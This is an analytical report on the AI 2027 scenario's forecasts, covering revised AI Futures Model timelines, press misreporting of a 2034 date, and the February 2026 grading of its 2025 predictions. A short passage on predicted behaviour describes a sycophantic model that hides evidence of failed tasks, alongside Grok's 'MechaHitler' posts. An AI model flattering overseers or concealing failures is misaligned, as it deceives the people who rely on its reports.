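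|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before SC arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as a separate input to research | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from two errors in the old model. First, an AI that permanently doubled the pace of research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, which ignored diminishing returns. Second, the model overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to SC, with a severalfold speedup well before coding was fully automated. About half of the second error came from the bug that titotal's backcast had exposed, and the other half from an optimistic choice of curve. In the new model, with Lifland's settings, AI sped up algorithmic research by only 1.1x at the end of 2025.

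Reviewers had already found versions of both mistakes, so part of the delay announced in December was already known.

Very little of the shift to later dates came from observed AI progress. Slower growth than expected in 80% time horizons accounted for 0.6 years, and the comparison left out Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50%. The team wrote that better modeling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The later dates are therefore not a sign that AI stalled in 2025.

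### The forecasts of January 2026

Neither forecaster simply adopted the model's dates. These are their medians at the time, with the AC figures from the December announcement and the TED-AI figures from the January correction:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AC, model output | 2029 | Late 2030 |
| AC, all things considered | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| TED-AI, all things considered | December 2030 | January 2035 |

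The April update gives the previous all-things-considered medians for AC as late 2029 and early 2032, slightly sooner than the dates in the table. For Kokotajlo, late 2029 also fits better with a TED-AI median of December 2030.

Lifland set his date for AC about a year and a half later than the model's because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, and by December he thought his later date for SC looked closer to the truth than the model's. This time he allowed less for errors because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also worried that companies could run short of good training data if AI-generated data proved a poor substitute, whereas the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms.

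He adjusted TED-AI in the opposite direction, to a year and a half earlier than the model's median, which was therefore around mid-2036. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expected companies with abundant AI labor to choose research that needs fewer chips.

Together, the two adjustments cut the gap between the median for AC and the median for TED-AI by more than half, from over five years in the model to two and a half years in Lifland's own forecast. The adjustments reflect factors that the model leaves out, so his view of takeoff depends at least as much on judgment as on the equations.

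Kokotajlo's intuition conflicted with the model, and he mostly trusted the model. He still found it hard to believe that AC was more than five years away, given how much coding agents had improved over the previous year. He added one year to the model's dates as a precaution and widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

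He had noticed that time horizons had grown faster since 2024. This might have been the start of a superexponential rise, but he leaned toward another explanation, that AI companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Scores on other benchmarks had sped up as well, and nobody expected those to be superexponential. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of the cost of training, but not for long afterward. He therefore thought that the benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two.

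Kokotajlo also mentioned private information that suggested earlier dates, and said he expected his next revision, in one to three months, to move his forecast earlier. This is odd, because a forecaster who already expects to revise in a particular direction has a reason to make part of that revision immediately.

### Objections to the equations

Kwa's main doubt about research taste was how the model treats extreme values. The model assumes that each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor, even far beyond the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would then have ideas roughly 50 times as good, and Kwa had no idea whether that was realistic.

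The team answered that the full model includes an upper limit on taste, so growth eventually slows, and that a constant factor works well near the human range. It had asked 12 people how much better top researchers are than others, and the answers implied nearly the same gain per standard deviation in the upper part of the range as over the whole upper half. The team advised treating such a small survey with great caution. Even a large survey would be weak evidence about the third stage, because it could cover only human researchers, and the disagreement is about what happens at levels of taste far above theirs.

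Averaging taste across a company's researchers is also questionable. The best few people decide what everyone else works on, so their taste probably deserves much more weight than an average gives it. The team agreed and said it had meant to try another formula but had not had time.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a more basic objection, arguing that taste is not a general ability. Researchers acquire it by running experiments, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. The commenter guessed that after about three orders of magnitude of progress, hardly any of the old taste would still be useful. If so, AI could not improve its taste much faster than it could run experiments, and the supply of chips would limit takeoff more than it does in the model. The team replied that tracking how taste builds up and fades would probably not change the results much. The commenter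 responded that growing taste is what drives the model's takeoff. That seems right, at least for the fastest simulations, and it is a strong reason to test the assumption.

Kwa also questioned the formula that combines labor with computing power. The team had set the formula's parameters by estimating what human researchers could do with much more or less computing power, or with unlimited coding labor. A superhuman researcher might design experiments that need fewer chips, or coordinate thousands of copies better than a manager coordinates people. The team accepted that AI labor should ideally carry a different penalty for working in parallel.

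The choice of formula matters too. Kwa preferred a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling. Lifland had rejected it because it implies unlimited progress if computing power grows without limit while the number of researchers stays the same. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, and thought the choice made little difference when the ratio of labor to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100, as it does here.

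### Objections to the time-horizon requirement

Time horizons become hard to interpret for very long tasks. A three-year project involves meetings, feedback and changes of plan, and Kwa said it was unclear how much of this an AI with a three-year horizon would still need. He called both three years and 125 years "complete overkill" for the point at which coding stops being the main obstacle to research. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125-year figure and said this was a large part of why he had chosen a lower one. Another reader noted that METR's basic measurements use simple tools, and that better software around a model can help it with longer tasks. The team conceded that this could justify a somewhat shorter requirement.

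A physicist writing on the blog rejected infinite time horizons. The physicist argued that a programmer might spend ten full years of a career writing software, so an AI that can manage ten-year tasks has already surpassed any single person. On this view, the horizon doesn't need to grow faster than exponentially.

Kokotajlo answered by describing a graph of performance on a task against time spent on it, with one line for a person and one for an AI. At present the AI's line starts higher but the person's rises faster, so the lines cross, and the time at which they cross is the AI's time horizon. As AI gets better at using extra time, the crossing point moves to the right. Once the AI's line is at least as steep as the person's, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite. He accepted that the real lines flatten out but said the conclusion still holds. He also called the physicist's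 alternative of exponential growth with a lower requirement reasonable, and users can choose it in the model.

A LessWrong commenter objected that the argument for an infinite horizon concerns how the measure behaves as AI improves, and provides no evidence that AI itself will improve sooner. If a ruler's markings are closer together toward one end, the reading climbs faster there, but the thing being measured does not grow any faster. The team replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace human coders, so reaching the required horizon sooner does mean reaching AC sooner. This reply holds only if the forecaster has chosen the right required horizon for a curve of that shape. Kokotajlo acknowledged that switching to an exponential might also mean changing the required horizon.

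Kwa's simpler model, which has eight parameters, avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons and research taste. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Human labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive because people work only on the remaining tasks. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.33x to 2x. The model's median date for f to reach 99% was in 2032, even though it excludes full automation and a superexponential trend.

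Kwa concluded that the main results hold in a simpler model, and that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The agreement is somewhat reassuring about the horizon parameters, since the simpler model doesn't use them. But Kwa built it in about 15 hours and took many of its values from other forecasting models, so it is not independent evidence for the date.

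### How the press arrived at 2034

On January 6, the Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. It quoted his November remark that progress was "somewhat slower", but presented this as a comparison with his own first prediction rather than with the scenario. In his next sentence in November, he had said that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario was published.

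Other outlets followed. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay to a "doom timeline". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc., reported that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034. It also claimed that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, about three years before that happens in the scenario's worse ending.

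In its correction, the AI Futures Project identified two errors behind the supposed delay. The reports compared 2027, which had been the authors' most likely year, with a result from the new model based on median parameters. Several also attributed that result to Kokotajlo. The model's website let visitors change the settings, but it opened with Lifland's median values, which produced later dates, and the 2034 figure evidently came from there. It was not Lifland's personal forecast either, because the website showed a single run with every parameter at its median. Such a run can give quite a different date from the median of thousands of simulations, and it did not include his adjustments.

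Median forecasts for the same milestone moved much less than the seven years the headlines implied. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035.

The team was partly responsible for the confusion. It had stated on the website that the default settings were Lifland's, but it admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

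The error continued to spread after the correction. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Voss replaced superintelligence with AGI and treated 2027, previously Kokotajlo's most likely year, as his median. By then, Kokotajlo had been moving his forecasts to earlier dates for six months.

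## How the February 2026 grading measured the pace of progress

The forecasts that newspapers misread in January 2026 came from a mathematical model. In February, the AI Futures Project based a forecast on the AI 2027 scenario itself. On February 12, Lifland posted a comparison of the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. The project estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, AI would take over coding in late 2027 or early 2028, rather than in early 2027 as in the scenario.

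### The four steps

The AI Futures Project describes the method this way:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future might go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the trajectory or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are roughly following it, estimate how fast.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the trajectory to match.

The team finished the first step when it published the scenario. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Kokotajlo told Collier that they began with the present and guessed what the near future would look like, inventing details where they had to. They then assumed that guess was right and guessed what the year after it would look like. Because each part of the story builds on the part before, it makes sense to ask how far along the story the real world is.

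The third step has no numerical test for whether events are "roughly following" the story. The AI Futures Project went through the story passage by passage and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. If it had judged that events were going in a different direction, the method would not have worked, because stretching the story's timeline would not correct the events in it.

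For numerical predictions, the AI Futures Project estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier. In its simplest form, this is the time it takes to reach a given level in AI 2027 divided by the time it takes in reality, both counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025. A multiplier of 1x means that real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5x means that it is half as fast.

### A worked example: OpenAI's valuation

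The AI Futures Project put its individual results in a spreadsheet and did not work through an example in the post, but the post's figures are enough to reconstruct one. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. About two months of progress in the scenario took about six months in reality, which gives a multiplier of 2/6, or 0.33x.

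Lifland later gave the team's own figure as 44%. Rounding to whole months could explain the difference. Counting from April 3, June runs from day 59 to day 88, and October from day 181 to day 211. Depending on the days chosen, the multiplier ranges from 0.28x to 0.49x. The range is wide because so little time passed between publication and grading that a few weeks change the result substantially.

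The result also depends on the date of grading, because a private company's valuation changes only when investors agree on a new price. At the end of 2025, nearly nine months after publication, OpenAI's latest valuation was still $500 billion. Dividing two months of story by those nine months gives a multiplier of 0.22x. Valuations then rose quickly. According to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion on May 28, 2026, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time. The scenario has the leading company at about $1 trillion in April 2026, so roughly 12 months of the story had taken a little under 14 months, a multiplier of almost 0.9x.

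By then a different company was the most valuable, so a grader has to decide which real company to compare with OpenBrain. A reader of the February post complained that the authors had described the race as very close without naming the leader. The authors used OpenAI for valuation and revenue.

### From 15 multipliers to one number

The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions, sorted them into categories, took the mean or median within each category, and averaged across the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, which it rounded to "roughly 65%". Across all 15 predictions, treated equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

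The two approaches differ mainly in how much weight they give to computing power. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned it, so it makes up 47% of a simple average. In an average across five categories, for example, it would make up only 20%. The authors thought 47% was too much. Most of their uncertainty about AI timelines is about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce, and other measures track capability more directly.

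That reasoning is sound, since chips are an input to AI progress and companies can buy them on schedule without getting the expected results. The choice also affects the result. With a mean of 75% over 15 predictions, the multipliers add up to 11.25. The AI Futures Project considered growth in computing power mostly on pace. If the seven predictions about it averaged 1x, the other eight must have averaged 0.53x, and if the seven averaged 0.9x, the others averaged 0.62x. The headline figure therefore combines a chip buildout that was close to schedule with slower progress on most other things.

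Counting by category creates a different imbalance, because a category with one or two predictions weighs as much as one with seven. The whole category for AI software R&D uplift is based on a single estimate by the AI Futures Project, which could not check it against a direct measurement. The project graded that estimate against two figures in the scenario, one for publicly available AIs and one for AIs inside the companies.

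### Turning the pace into dates

To convert the pace into a date, the authors count how long after April 2025 something happens in the story, divide by the multiplier, and add the result to April 2025. The AI Futures Project wrote this out in a footnote to its August 2026 update:

real date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / multiplier

The start of 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the date to December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after April 2025, and dividing 33 by 0.65 gives about 51 months, which moves the date to mid-2029. The authors' unadjusted range for takeoff is therefore late 2027 to mid-2029.

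This calculation treats the whole of 2027 as the takeoff, but in the scenario the superhuman coder (SC) doesn't arrive until March. Starting from March instead gives March 2028, which is why a caption in the grading post puts full automation of coding in "late 2027 to early 2028".

The other ways of averaging give quite different dates:

| Multiplier | How the authors got it | Start of 2027 in the story becomes | End of 2027 in the story becomes |
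|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58x | Lowest average across categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65x | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75x | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84x | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The slowest and fastest of the four rows differ by 11 months on the date for automated coding and by about a year and a half on the date for superintelligence, though all four come from the same 15 grades.

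The AI Futures Project adjusted the dates because it expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow down. A pace measured in 2025, when computing power was growing fast, would then be too high for later years. The team set up the AI Futures Model so that takeoff would happen on the 65% schedule if there were no slowdown. When they added the slowdown, takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

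A delay can lead to more delay if it pushes progress into a period when computing power grows more slowly. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4x a year through 2027, partly because the world would have more chips and partly because the leader would use a larger share of them. After 2027, he expected limits on silicon wafer production to cut the growth of chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. If chips kept getting 1.35x more efficient each year, the computing power of each year's output would grow by 1.7x instead of 2.2x. In the original scenario, superintelligence arrives just before that slowdown, but at 65% of the pace, much of the takeoff happens after it.

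The adjustment may be somewhat too large, since the AI Futures Model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The authors also warned that slower growth in effective compute does not always make progress look slower to observers.

The adjusted date for full automation of coding, mid-2028, was still earlier than Kokotajlo's median at the time, 2029, and Lifland's, in the early 2030s. The grading's two-year takeoff matched Lifland's median but was about twice as long as Kokotajlo's. The grading therefore gave both of them a reason to expect automated coding sooner, and gave Kokotajlo a reason to expect a slower takeoff afterward.

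### One ratio for a story that speeds up

Dividing by 0.65 is exactly right only if every part of the story takes longer by the same proportion, including the growth in AI's help with research. In the story, progress speeds up as AI's boost to algorithmic research rises from 1.5x in early 2026 to about 5x when SC arrives a year later.

Nine months of data can't show whether the ratio will stay constant. At 65% of the scenario's pace, real events covered about six months of the story between April and December 2025, leaving them about three months behind. If they stay three months behind, AI would automate coding around April 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2028. If the ratio stays constant instead, the delay would grow to 11 months for coding and 18 months for superintelligence. The delay could grow even faster if AI helps less with research than the story assumes, because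 the story's 2027 events depend on that help.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier review from outside the project, described the lateness as a delay rather than a ratio. Published six months after the scenario, it found that the predictions for August 2025 had mostly come true in September, weeks rather than months late. For example, an AI's score for using a computer passed the August projection on October 3. That is a multiplier of 0.66x to 0.82x, depending on which day in August is used for the projection. Describing this result as "a few weeks late" leads to very different expectations for 2027 than describing it as "two-thirds to four-fifths of the pace."

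Alexander, who wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo and colleagues, mentioned that review on Astral Codex Ten in October 2025 and warned that the success of the early predictions isn't necessarily strong evidence for the later ones. The early predictions, he wrote, were mostly straightforward extrapolations of benchmark scores, while the later ones depend on a more controversial theory of AI improving itself. His warning also applies to the grading, because the 0.65x multiplier measures the pace of the extrapolated part of the story, and the AI Futures Project used it to date the part that depends on that theory.

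The AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. The ratio has also changed since February. The second grading, in August 2026, put it at 70% to 90%, though with some changes in method.

### The authors as their own graders

Some of the inputs, such as OpenAI's revenue or a published benchmark score, required little judgment, but others required a lot. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use in training, so the AI Futures Project had to estimate the size of the largest training run, with what it called "extremely wide uncertainty". It estimated uplift mostly from surveys and its staff's own impressions. For time horizons, it had to choose between two versions of the scenario's curve, one of which contained an error, and the choice determined whether actual progress was on pace with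 the scenario or well behind it.

To their credit, the graders published the individual grades and reported the higher averages as well as the one they preferred. That average made their scenario look less accurate, but it was also closer to what they already believed. The 84% median would have put automated coding in May 2027, well before either forecaster's median, whereas 65% implied dates nearer to Kokotajlo's. None of this suggests that they picked the lower number for that reason, and their argument against overweighting computing power is good. Graders with no forecasts of their own would still have been more convincing, especially on uplift.

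Another choice, though probably a harmless one, was to stop the grading exactly at the end of 2025, as the AI Futures Project confirmed in a reply to comments on the post. The grading therefore left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, two coding models that Anthropic and OpenAI released shortly before the post appeared. The team doubted that including them would have changed the result much.

### Steve Newman's objection

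Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued that the average hides the measure that matters most. The second half of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the AI Futures Project had graded reality at only 17% on AI software R&D uplift. Newman thought the 65% figure mainly reflected measures less directly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and datacenter construction. He acknowledged that the companies' finances were doing better, at 80%.

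Kokotajlo replied that revenue is quite directly related to real-world capability and had overtaken the scenario since the grading. Lifland explained that the 80% was an average of revenue, which was already ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was at 44%. By their exchange in spring 2026, he considered valuation about on trend too.

Kokotajlo said that the 17% figure for uplift was easy to misread. AI 2027 came out before METR released the results of its trial with experienced programmers, and it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate for early 2025 but still graded progress against the original one. He thought uplift had been rising about as steeply as the scenario predicted, but from a lower starting point.

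As an example with invented numbers, suppose the story has uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x over some period, but it actually rises from 1.0x to 1.25x. The real increase is 0.25, or 83% of the predicted 0.3. A grader who keeps the old starting point of 1.2x would measure an increase of only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

The two readings lead to very different dates. The authors' estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, so on this measure reality was roughly nine months behind AI 2027. If uplift keeps rising as steeply as in the scenario, it will reach the scenario's level for the start of 2027 around October 2027. If progress were really moving at 17% of the scenario's speed, it would not reach that level until 2035.

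Kokotajlo's reply therefore answers the claim that uplift is growing at a sixth of the expected rate. It also raises a problem for the headline figure, which counts the 17% as a speed. If the figure were an average of five categories, for example, replacing 0.17x with 1x would raise it by 17 percentage points. In their reply to comments, the authors suggested that the scenario's uplift forecast had "arguably" received an unfairly harsh grade.

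Newman's concern about the weighting is harder to dismiss. An average across categories gives research speed-up no more weight than revenue, although the scenario's takeoff requires research speed-up. The level of uplift matters as well as how fast it rises, because AI that speeds up a company's research by 10% helps much less with building the next model than AI that speeds it up by 50%. Lifland conceded that the lower estimate was "still a relevant change of mind", and that uplift, unlike the other measures, was an educated guess.

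## What the grading found, prediction by prediction

The 17% for uplift was the lowest of a very uneven set of grades. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's revenue had run slightly ahead of the scenario and that computing power had mostly kept up. OpenAI's valuation and scores on a well-known coding benchmark were behind. The main results other than valuation were these:

| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome | Grade |
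|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Total computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth | Mostly on pace |
| Largest training run | 200 times GPT-4's computation | Probably no clear increase over GPT-4.5 | Possibly behind |
| 80% time horizon | A rising curve, in two versions | METR's measurements | 1.04x or 0.66x |
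| AI software R&D uplift | Nearing 1.5x | About the level originally assumed for early 2025 | 0.17x |

### Two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems. By the AI Futures Project's count, the best score was 72% when AI 2027 was published, and the scenario predicted that it would rise 13 points, to 85%, by the end of August 2025, five months later. It rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%, a score set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Scores improved later in the year, but the best at the end of December was still only 80.9%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The progress predicted for five months had therefore not happened after nine, which puts the multiplier for this prediction below about 0.55x.

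The miss is weaker evidence about coding ability than its size suggests, because 85% is close to the highest score achievable in practice. Epoch AI has run many models on the benchmark, and together they have solved 87% of the problems. To reach 85%, one model would have had to solve nearly everything that any of them had solved. Analysts also think 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. However, the benchmark dates from 2023, so newer models' training data may include some of the solutions, and their scores may overstate their ability.

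The scenario also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Operator, an OpenAI agent, had scored 38%, and a typical skilled person scores about 70%. In mid-July the best score was 45%. It rose to about 61% on September 29 and 70% on October 3, so this prediction came true about a month late.

The two later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. *Checking in on AI-2027*, the outside review from October 2025, treats the versions as interchangeable. That seems reasonable, since the new version did not raise every model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 28% to 36%, while Operator's fell from 38% to 31%.

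### Revenue and computing power

OpenAI's annualized revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about 10% higher than predicted. The AI Futures Project considers revenue a decent indicator of how much AI is worth to its users.

Growth in total computing power was mostly on pace too. Dean had expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the power capacity of OpenAI's datacenters grew about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so computing power must have grown faster than power capacity.

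The largest training run was the possible exception. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and its next model, Agent-1, takes four times as many. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, though it could not rule out that one had done so in secret. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before the scenario came out, and *Checking in on AI-2027* points out that even GPT-5 took less computation. Companies can buy many more chips without doing a larger training run, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

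### Two grades for the same time horizons

METR's measurements of 80% time horizons got a grade of 0.66x against the published curve, which contained a coding error, and 1.04x against another curve. Each doubling of the time horizon was meant to take 15% less time than the one before, but the AI Futures Project later discovered that the code applied the 15% reduction to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon instead.

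Doubling the logarithm of a number squares the number. With horizons measured in minutes, an ordinary doubling takes a horizon from 16 to 32, while doubling its logarithm takes it from 16 to 256. Because of the error, the published curve rose too fast in 2025, but it ended up near the intended curve at the start of 2027.

For the higher grade, the AI Futures Project went back to the April 2025 forecasting model and kept only the simulations in which a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. It then picked a central simulation and adjusted it for METR's changes to its set of tasks. The resulting path rises more slowly in 2025 than either the published curve or the intended one, and real progress was just ahead of it.

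The 0.66x is the fair grade for the public forecast, since it uses the curve readers saw. The 1.04x is a better test of whether the measurements so far are compatible with SC in March 2027, at least according to the April model. They were compatible, but the authors chose this path after publication, and it leaves most of the growth for later. The central path reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Getting there from GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025 would take eight more doublings in under 17 months, or about one every two months. In December 2025, the authors estimated a doubling time of 5.5 to 6 months.

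So it was fairly easy to be on pace with this curve at the end of 2025, but staying on pace would be much harder. The AI Futures Project added that a prediction made with its newer model would have received a grade between the two.

### Why uplift scored worst

The 17% mainly reflects the AI Futures Project's lower estimate of uplift in early 2025. AI 2027 had started from a speedup of about 10% in algorithmic research, and nearly all of the year's growth was needed to reach that level.

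There was little direct evidence for any of these figures. Anthropic had surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. By Kwa's method, that would make research as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast, compared with the scenario's 1.5 times for early 2026. The staff may also have overestimated the speedup, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

### Agents and coding tools

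The predictions without numbers did better. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and few people used such agents regularly.

Coding agents did much better, as the scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By September 2025 it was bringing in over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The scenario also has programmers instructing these agents through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, but this practice did not become especially common. The project thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected. AI also helped a good deal with the coding in AI research, though less with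 the rest of the research.

Some of the predictions were safe. The scenario says that companies train a model on internet text, train it to follow instructions, and write a document that sets out how it should behave. All of that was already true in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project called it an easy prediction. Other predictions were too vague to grade strictly. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently" instead of finishing them. Outsiders do suspect that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are all versions of one underlying model. A reader of the grading had expected retraining every day or week and gave this prediction a B or B-minus, but the scenario doesn't have daily updates until January 2027.

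Another reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when the published curve puts Agent-1's 80% time horizon between a week and a month. No model in 2025 came close to that. The verdicts are reasonable as judgments about what kinds of things AI did and how people used it, but they provide little evidence about how capable it was.

### Hacking, bioweapons and behavior

In AI 2027, Agent-1 is a good hacker because the training that teaches it to write code and browse the web also teaches it to break into systems. The AI Futures Project judged that by the end of 2025 AI was very good at helping human hackers, but it was unclear how well AI could hack on its own.

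AI 2027 also predicted that Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help in designing bioweapons. The AI Futures Project considered this on track because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to "High" and Anthropic had moved to stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. One reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for those safeguards, which is much weaker than finding that a model could help someone build a weapon. Epoch AI, however, wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met OpenAI's standard for "High", which includes meaningful help to people with only basic training in a relevant field.

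The scenario's model is often sycophantic, telling researchers what they want to hear. In a few staged demonstrations, it also hides evidence that it has failed at a task. The AI Futures Project did not object to either prediction, but it questioned the next one, that AI products in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die.

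In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. The AI Futures Project agreed that this was as extreme as the earlier incidents, but called it only a potential counterexample because a footnote in the scenario limits the prediction to behavior that users did not encourage, and Grok's behavior was partly prompted by users. Chatbots mostly respond to what people write, so that exemption could excuse almost any incident, and it is fairer to count this one as at least a partial miss.

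### A closer race

The clearest qualitative miss was OpenBrain's lead. The scenario puts its rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted there was a leader at all, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

The companies also kept their models internal for less time than the scenario suggests. The same reader guessed that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies did. The authors agreed that the gap was small and said they had forgotten to mention it.

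The close race fits with the low grade for uplift. In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, and faster than its competitors do. If AI was speeding up progress by only around 10% by the end of 2025, it could not have given any company much of a lead. The top companies also all had coding agents of similar quality, so even a larger speedup might not have separated them.

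### The AI Digest survey

Another set of forecasts for 2025 helps show which of the scenario's errors other people shared. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that Lifland co-founded. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the analysis is not independent of the scenario's authors. The forecasts, however, mostly came from other people.

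| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

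The AI Futures Project cited the survey because the survey's forecasters had also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. But they overestimated only that one of the five benchmarks. They were almost exactly right on two and too low on the other two, by 13 points on OSWorld and 20 on Cybench. SWE-bench Verified therefore looks like an exception, and an unlucky choice for a scenario that made few benchmark predictions.

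Epoch AI read the explanations that some forecasters had written. Many expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly because companies were training their models to do well on it. Some expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would draw attention to how dangerous their models were.

The largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8x. The scenario did much better. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, more than the survey's median for three companies, although it had the advantage of being written a few months later.

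OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "High" that year. Forecasters had given this only a 30% chance, so the scenario's prediction about bioweapons was not an easy one. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than others but were about equally accurate. Epoch AI also noted that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think full automation is decades away, because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. A good grade on one year of benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence about when AI will automate research.

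### Why other graders reached different verdicts

Outside reviewers' verdicts on the same scenario ranged from "twice as slow" to "weeks late". *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (mid-July 2025) gave the slowest estimate. It looked only at the two benchmark predictions, found results well short of both, and guessed that reaching them would take about twice as long as the scenario allowed. Applying that factor to the whole scenario would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029.

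An AI 2027 co-author replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August and apologized for not making that clear, but he still mostly agreed with the review. The review's date mattered a great deal because benchmark scores jump when companies release new models. OSWorld scores were 20 points below the target in July but had passed it by early October.

*Checking in on AI-2027* appeared just after that jump, which is one reason it found the scenario only about a month late. The other is that it counted more generous scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reports some results for which a model tries each problem many times and a second program picks the most promising answer. The verdict depends heavily on whether these count:

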